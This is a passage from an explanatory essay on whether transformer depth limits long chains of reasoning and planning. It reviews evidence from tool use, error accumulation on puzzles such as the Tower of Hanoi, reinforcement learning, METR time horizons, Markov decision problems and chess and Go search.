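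One remedy is to have the model stop periodically, write a summary, and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the amount of text the model must hold at any one time then depends on how much memory the computation needs, not on how many steps it takes. They tested this on small transformers that learned to solve sudokus by trying numbers and backtracking. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept everything in one long chain failed beyond a certain length, though larger ones got further. A half-finished strategy may not be as easy to summarise exactly as a sudoku grid.

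### Handing the steps to a processor

Many language models can also make tool calls. The model writes a short program, or a request to an existing one, and the surrounding software runs the program on an ordinary processor and returns the output to the model as text. The program can contain a loop, so a few dozen tokens can start a billion steps of computation.

Marcus's scrambling example, with its 40,000 internal rounds of SHA1, shows the difference between writing out steps and calling a program. Each round produces a new 32-bit number, which needs at least two tokens, so a model writing out the steps must produce at least 80,000 tokens without a mistake, which takes about 13 minutes. A program that does the same job takes perhaps 50 tokens, or half a second, to write. At ten cycles per round, the processor then runs it in about a seventh of a millisecond.

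Tools reduce total work as well as depth. In the step-by-step method for linear equations, the model rewrites the remaining equations each time it eliminates an unknown. For 200 equations in 200 unknowns, it would write about 4 million numbers, which would take more than 11 hours. A processor can solve the same system with a few million multiplications and subtractions in roughly a hundredth of a second.

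This division of labour suits language models because they have long been better at writing programs than at executing them. Nye and colleagues noted in 2021 that models often could not predict a program's output even when they could solve the task it was written for. A model that can call a tool to run the program does not need to predict its output.

The processor's 2.6 × 10^14 cycles a day are only useful for steps that someone can specify in advance. They can run a molecular simulation, which applies the same physical rule repeatedly, or search through designs if a program can test each one. They can't simulate an economy whose rules nobody has written down, however many cycles are available. If every step needs the language model's judgement, such as whether a line of argument is promising, the loop has to return to the model each time. Even if each judgement took a single token, the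 model could make at most 8.64 million of them a day in one sequence.

### Whether tools refute the argument or concede it

A sceptic can fairly object that when a model calls a program, the program does the computation because the transformer couldn't. Some researchers who study chain length come close to agreeing. Amiri and colleagues ask whether any realistic model of a transformer allows much shorter chains that training can find. If none does, they write, tool use or a better architecture is probably unavoidable even for many problems in TC0. Tomlinson and colleagues likewise see the computation that long chains require as a reason to look for new architectures or more effective use of tools.

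But the strong conclusion is false even without tools. By writing out polynomially many tokens, the same network, running as it always does, can solve any problem in P. The reason to use tools is a version of the weak conclusion, that writing out long mechanical computations token by token is hopelessly inefficient. LeCun was right about that, and the inefficiency is a factor of about 300,000 if one compares the model's layers with the processor's cycles.

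The concession matters little for a forecast of what scaled-up language models will be able to do in the world, because the systems that developers deploy can run programs. Human engineers don't simulate molecules by hand either, and few people would say that they therefore can't design them. A sceptic who excludes tools is making a claim only about what a model can compute without them. To support a claim about planning or design, the sceptic would have to show that these tasks need long sequences of steps that no program can take over, and that a model either generates tokens too slowly to carry out those steps or can't get them right.

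## Whether models stay accurate over long chains of steps

A language model sometimes gets a step wrong, which a processor almost never does, and in a long chain one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. The simplest estimate of how often a chain succeeds assumes that every step has the same probability *p* of being right, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time.

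Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. The longest chain that a model completes with a success rate of *s* has

length ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

steps, which gives the following figures.

| Errors per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 69 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 223 |
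| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 693,147 | 223,143 |

For even odds on a million steps, the error rate has to be about 7 in 10 million.

In a 2023 slide, LeCun used the same assumptions to argue that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from these assumptions. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it lets a model complete chains ten times longer. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of the tasks a model can finish keeps growing quickly.

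Each of these assumptions can fail. If a model catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Accuracy can also be worse than the assumptions imply, because one mistake may make the next more likely, or a model may get a particular step wrong every time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes models that misread a column of data early in a job and then reuse the result, so the final output is consistent but wrong.

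### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of tests using long multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and the problem of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The paper also derives conditions under which errors accumulate as a computation gets deeper or wider.

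Models have improved at multiplication since then. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, but all failed at 15. The models could manage long addition, but long multiplication takes far more steps. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, and multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225. If a model has a 50% chance of getting all 64 products right, independent errors alone would lower its chance of getting all 225 right to about 9%.

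*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the best-known puzzle experiment. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

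On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves). Models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves), and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

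*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, points out a mistake in another of the puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

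Lawsen's other objection is about output length. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, so it can't explain a collapse at eight or nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, citing one that wrote that it would break off "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models could write out the algorithm, but not that they could have carried out the 32,767 moves themselves.

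*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the Apple results as a sign that models like these are very unlikely to lead to general AI. But it conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and that people invented computers to handle such large, tedious problems.

A later experiment suggests that the collapse comes mostly from small errors accumulating. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's tests, along a curve that fits an accumulation of small random errors. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why, in Apple's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks before its first error, yet failed before move 50 with twelve.

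### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had completed fewer than half its runs without an error by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

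One reason is that the models got worse as they went along. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones or with planted errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate a model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another. Very large models stayed accurate over a long history if it was correct, but they were just as prone to self-conditioning.

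Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to get the answer right rather than continue the pattern of errors. Their earlier reasoning was also no longer in the context, and they didn't refer back to their old answers, which may be enough to explain the result.

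In a second test, the models received all the words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column shows the error rate that the independence formula gives for that length.

| Model | Words added | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
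| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

No model could handle more than six words when it had to answer without written reasoning. This task tests accuracy more than depth, because a model can add parts of a sum in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where the order matters. Again, the models could hardly start without written reasoning and did much better with it.

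Later work suggests that a model can lose track of where it is in a long task even when it does each step correctly. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of extra text into a long, simple task did far more damage to the model's running count than to its handling of the individual items.

### A million steps without an error

Another approach is to limit each call to the model to one step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Because the calls left out the rest of the history, the model had no older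 mistakes to imitate.

The system asked for each move several times and accepted the first answer that was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors agree on one wrong answer, which is the worst case, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, so the whole task succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of success, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the votes for each move can run in parallel.

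The system also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong and tended to repeat the same mistake. It finished the puzzle without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

This refutes the claim that language models must become inaccurate after some number of steps. It doesn't show that they can do the harder parts of planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

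In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. In this puzzle, two rows of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave models the strategy and ran them one move at a time. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, set to reason only briefly, completed the whole puzzle.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With lookahead |
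|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces and never with 15, so the number of steps can't explain its failure with 15. The model got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. In the last column, whenever the votes disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the system combined the results. Writing out more moves gave the model a chance to detect that a move led to a contradiction. Different models had trouble with different moves, so combining several models might also help.

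### Training on answers a program can check

The results so far partly support the premise that prompting can't supply the missing computation. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help the models Apple tested, and when Sinha and colleagues told models to check their earlier answers, the benefit was small and mixed. Training and splitting the work among many model calls both helped much more.

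The usual method is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Developers collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics with a numerical answer or code that has to pass tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, and the program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. Chains in which the model checks a result or goes back after a contradiction succeed more often on hard problems, so training makes these habits more common.

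Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of batches of 64 attempts will contain a correct answer, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the other batches. This has led researchers to dispute whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only bring out those it already had.

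*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solve at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 70% and the base model 5%, but with 100 attempts the base model solves 99%. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' chains of reasoning. They conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve, whereas training on a stronger model's output can add new ways of reasoning.

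Some evidence suggests that reasoning training can extend what a base model can do. Shojaee and colleagues found that base models caught up with reasoning models on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models kept their lead on puzzles of medium difficulty when both used the same number of tokens. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems come in a suitable order. Such an order would help with the shortage of early successes. Lucky guesses may also inflate the base models' scores. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of finding the right one.

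For long chains, the dispute matters less than it seems. A base model with 99% accuracy per step completes 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9%, it succeeds about 37% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the model has learned nothing new, because it could already produce the correct chain before training, but only the trained model succeeds often enough to be useful.

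### Time horizons in human working time

METR, a research organisation, gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also been timed on. The models can write out their reasoning. A model's time horizon at 50% success is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

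METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because few of them are long enough for the best models to fail. The tests of Astra without written reasoning had the same problem. Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing also vary. The January figures imply a doubling every 89 days since 2024, while several later estimates are closer to four months.

METR also reports a time horizon at 80% success. By the earlier formula, this would be about a third of the 50% horizon if errors came at a constant rate per minute of human work. In METR's first paper (2025), it was only about a fifth. The independence model therefore doesn't fit these tasks well, perhaps because some short tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy. The UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, so the horizon is also growing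 at the higher success rate.

None of these figures measures the number of serial steps. Someone moving one disk per second would need 12 days nonstop to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, but a program of a few lines solves it at once. A software engineer may spend an hour searching through documentation that a model has largely memorised. METR's tasks also let models run programs, which can carry out billions of steps in an hour. A time horizon of 16 hours is good evidence that a system can keep a long job on course, which the weak conclusion calls into question, but it is little evidence of how deep a computation the transformer itself has done.

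### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

Mathematics is further evidence, because one false step can invalidate a proof. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with final answers that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated. Epoch's corrections, published in June 2026, addressed errors that the specialists who wrote the problems had made in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

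A correct final answer doesn't prove that every step was right, and a model may reach it by a shortcut, but scores this high are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors inevitably ruin long reasoning. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) separates finding a solution from carrying it out. Given a sketch of the solution, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within the first block of reasoning and 168 within eight blocks. A Claude Opus model rose from 113 to 153, so longer reasoning still helped it carry out a known plan. Without a sketch, GPT-5.5's remaining failures came mostly from not finding the idea.

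The Erdős problems, a public list of more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, are closer to real research because many have no known answer, but results on them are also easier to misinterpret. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found existing solutions in the published literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, pointed out that "open" on the list means only that he doesn't know of a solution. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported a stronger case, problem 728, which AI tools had solved more or less on their own after some feedback on a first attempt. Proof-checking software can verify every step of results like this, which also gives developers a reliable signal for training.

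### Tasks whose answers come late

Most of these methods depend on quick, exact checks. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. The voting systems check whether proposed moves are identical. Two business plans are never identical, so a vote between them measures only which one the model tends to prefer. Where nobody can tell that a step was wrong, the simple formula becomes realistic again.

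*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tests models on a guessing game in which each answer about a hidden article should halve the number of candidates, so 16 articles take four rounds. One wrong answer rules out the right article, and the player asking the questions can't detect or correct the mistake. Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games with 16 articles. Five other leading models gave none in 40 games of that size, but they also lost games of other sizes to wrong answers.

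Having models check each other's work helps less as the work gets longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in records of other models' work, and their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of the records. Feedback from outside the models may remain more useful as the work gets longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate chains of physical events. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones, but its score fell much less when it used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

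*KellyBench* (2026) is a harder case because the feedback is slow and noisy. Models bet on football matches over a whole season and could revise their strategy as results came in. Claude Opus 4.6 made money in only about a third of simulated seasons. In one run, a model wrote three reviews of its own performance, each of which correctly blamed the same two errors in its forecasts, so it had evidently not fixed them after the first review.

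*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats as open whether reliability on such tasks improves with scale at all. There is strong evidence for puzzles, sums and mathematics that it does, or that training and voting can compensate where it doesn't. There is much less evidence either way for tasks with late or ambiguous results, and a developer can't collect it faster than the results arrive.

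## Long-range planning and strategy

Planning means choosing actions for their later consequences. A company that wants to build a factory abroad has to learn how suppliers, officials and competitors are likely to respond, find a series of actions that should produce a working factory, and carry them out. Learning requires information, finding a plan usually requires search, and carrying it out requires accuracy over many steps. The premise that superhuman planning takes too many serial steps applies mainly to finding the plan, because a model that already has a good plan can follow it one step at a time.

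### Markov decision problems

The standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision problem. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each of the others. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

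Suppose a factory can run a machine hard, which earns 10 a day but has a 50% chance of breaking it for good, or gently, which earns 6 and never breaks it. On the last day it is best to run the machine hard and earn 10. On the day before, running it hard is worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 and running it gently is worth 6 + 10 = 16, so gently is better. In general, if *V*(*s*, *t*) is the value of being in state *s* with *t* days left, then

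*V*(*s*, *t*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′, *t* − 1)],

where *r* is the reward for action *a*, *p* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all the states *s*′. The calculation starts from the last day and works backwards. A plan for 1,000 days takes 1,000 rounds in order, although all the states in one round can run in parallel.

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is P-complete, so it most likely has no fast parallel method. This holds for plans with a fixed end date and for endless plans that either discount later rewards or minimise the average cost.

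They also proved that all three versions parallelise very well when chance plays no part. The best plan is then a route through the states, and a planner can join short routes at their best midpoints. As in the treasure hunt, each round doubles the distance covered, so a 1,000-step plan takes about ten rounds. This method doesn't work when chance is involved, because the right action halfway through depends on where the first half happened to lead. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) points out that Markov decision problems therefore vary in difficulty.

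Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from the 1987 result that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in one forward pass. The inference is reasonable for long problems with random outcomes, but it doesn't extend to a model that can write out intermediate steps. The problem in the 1987 result can be solved in polynomial time, so a polynomial number of written tokens is enough, and a short program is far quicker. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 1,000 days, the backward calculation takes about 10 billion multiplications, which a single processor core can do in seconds.

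A more serious obstacle is that the 1987 method requires a list of all the states. A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible states, too many to list. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that these problems range from highly parallelisable to requiring exponential memory, depending on how the problem is described and what kind of policy is allowed.

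Planning also becomes much harder when the planner can't see the whole state, as in most real situations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning under this condition is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. They also found that probably no planner can follow an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited preparation. Training is a kind of preparation, so this result also limits learned shortcuts. But the limit is on following an optimal policy in the worst case. It applies to people too, and a superhuman planner only has to plan better than they do.

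### A task where even a good plan is serial

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* describes a task in which a nearly optimal plan is no easier to find than an optimal one. An agent sees two circuits made of AND and OR gates, one complicated and the other a plain chain of known length. When it picks a gate from one circuit, the other circuit disappears. It can then pick one more gate at each step. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked. Otherwise it gets nothing.

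A good first choice depends on how deep in the complicated circuit a gate can still output 1. A theorem from 1988 shows that computing even a rough estimate of this depth is P-complete. An agent that always chose well would provide such an estimate, since an experimenter could offer it chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and note where its choice switches. So if TC is smaller than P, every parallel decision rule earns less than 1% of the best reward in at least one version of the task, and the same holds for any other fraction.

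This task does not contradict the finding that planning without chance parallelises well, even though nothing in it is random, because it has so many possible states. A state here is the set of gates picked so far, and a circuit of 100 gates allows about 10^30 such sets.

The task is highly artificial. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues designed it so that the agent's first choice would reveal the answer to a problem already known to be hard. Their theorem doesn't show that ordinary decisions resemble this one, or how often a parallel rule would do badly. It also gives no reason to think a language model would fail at the task if the model could write out the gates' values one by one or call a program.

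Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also argue that learning a policy by trial and error is serial. To score a long series of actions accurately, the learner must go through it step by step, because each situation depends on the one before. Running many series side by side makes the average score less noisy but doesn't shorten any of them. They cite an experiment in which a network with eight layers of 256 units learned to control a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers of 4,096 units. This is good evidence that depth can matter more than width, but GPT-3 already has 12 times as many layers as the better network.

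### Board games with and without search

Board games allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the same trained network with and without search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, searches by running many simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that have done well so far, that the network gives a high probability, or that earlier simulations have seldom visited. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it in one pass, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays one of the most visited moves.

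Training then adjusts the network to predict the game's winner and the moves the search rated highest. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. With each round, the network learns to produce some of the search's results without searching.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, measured how much AlphaGo Zero still depended on search after training. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated highest, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. If the Elo formula holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

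The network alone, rated 3,055, was still only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. One pass through a larger network might be able to achieve more. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago and suggests that a network up to 100 times larger might have played better after the same training time. Larger networks are slower, though, so they allow less search within a time limit.

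In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a transformer can learn about chess from another program's search. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning for 15.3 billion combinations of position and move. At 50 milliseconds each, this took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the model runs once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

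This model reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs, it reached only 2,299, while the Stockfish setting it learned from reached 2,713. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament, but its ratings aren't comparable with the Lichess ratings against people.

| Tournament rating | Move predictor, no search | Position or move evaluator, no search | 400 simulations |
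|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | – | 2,299 | – |

Search added 440 to 480 points even over the better of the two ways of playing without it. The networks without search had therefore learned much, but not all, of what search finds. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether scaling would close the remaining gap to Stockfish.

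Memorised positions can't explain the transformer's results, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in its test puzzles appeared in training. In won games, however, several moves could each have a predicted chance of winning near 100%. Because the model chose afresh each turn, it could start one winning plan, switch to another and never finish either. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move when the five best all looked certain to win, so the ratings reflect a little outside help.

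### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one position. For example, it would play about as well searching four positions as the original network did searching 64.

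Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training. He suggests that the two trade off because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. Training can therefore be worth the computation for a system that faces the same kind of decision millions of times, but a system that faces a unique decision may do better to search.

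The training needed for perfect play grows sevenfold each time the board gets one row and column larger. On the 9 × 9 board it took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the sevenfold growth continued, a 19 × 19 board would take nearly 100,000 years on the same card. But beating people doesn't require perfect play, and the full AlphaGo Zero learned to beat them at Go on a 19 × 19 board in days.

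Villalobos and Atkinson examined the same trade-off in 2023. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* plots their Hex data and reports that more search improved play at every level of training, and that only programs with search played perfectly. It presents this as evidence that serial computation matters. But a larger search also does more total computation, so the data don't show whether play improved because the computation was serial or because there was more of it.

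### Looking ahead inside one pass

A network without search may still look ahead somewhat within its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that handles each square of the board like a token. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

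The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied the network's internal state for one square from the changed version into the original. Most squares made little difference, but the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, made a large one. At layer 10, replacing that square's state lowered the odds of the right first move by an amount that would reduce a 50% probability to 13%.

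Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that passes information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Setting one of this head's attention values to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, had a similarly large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. A simple probe trained on the network's internal states predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

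So a network can learn to look ahead in one pass, at least by a couple of moves. The selection of puzzles favoured this result, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, concludes that learned habits can override the look-ahead.

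### How much of search is serial

In principle, search needs very few serial steps. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (counting both players' moves) leads to about 730 million positions. With enough processors, a program could evaluate all of them at once. It would then work backwards through six rounds, taking the best of 30 values on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's. Each round takes five serial steps, so all six take 30, compared with thousands in one forward pass. Looking one move further adds five steps but multiplies the total work by 30.

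Working in sequence saves most of that work. Once a program has found a strong reply to a bad move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, this pruning reduces the 730 million positions to about 54,000. A search like AlphaGo Zero's saves work in a similar way, by using the results of earlier simulations to guide later ones. The serial steps are valuable because the full parallel search is too large to run.

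Search also runs well on many processors in practice. AlphaGo Fan used 176 graphics processors and AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's specialised chips. Jones found that in Hex, a player with twice the computation of its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. A player who draws twice as many random numbers as their opponent has the same odds in a game where the highest number wins. The draws in that game are independent, so they could happen at once. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that much of the benefit of search comes from considering more options.

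Network depth also matters, up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues compared small models with the same number of parameters and found that puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. None of these experiments held the number of evaluated positions fixed while varying how many were evaluated in sequence, so they can't show exactly how much of the benefit of search comes from total computation and how much from sequential steps. But they suggest that total computation is the larger constraint, and that a few dozen layers are enough to judge a board well without search.

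### Can language models plan?

The best-known doubts about planning in language models come from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. His group's PlanBench tests use simple worlds such as Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, but almost none when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. In 2024 Kambhampati argued that language models can't plan or check plans on their own and mostly retrieve something close to what they have read. He recommended using them to propose plans that an outside program checks.

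Reasoning models soon weakened the first half of this claim. His group reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 53% of the renamed ones, but it solved only about a quarter of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a respected conventional planning program. GPT-5 did worse when they scrambled the names, but its performance dropped less than that of earlier models.

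Renaming the blocks doesn't change how many steps a solution takes. A model that fails only after the renaming therefore has enough depth for the task but needs familiar wording to solve it. This supports Kambhampati's point about retrieval and weakens the case that such failures come from too few serial steps.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests planning together with learning. Models play unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at release scored 0.5%. In July 2026, ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30%.

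GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day in September 2026, and they differed because of the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its record of the game. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and says it isn't claiming Astra is a general intelligence.

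The higher score also matters for the argument about depth. The network had the same number of layers in both tests, so a forward pass too short for the games can't explain the missing 37 points on the standard harness. A more likely cause is how much of its earlier observations and reasoning the model could use. But the games are small worlds with clear goals and instant feedback, so even a score of 99.9% is weak evidence about strategy over months.

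### Simulated businesses and negotiation

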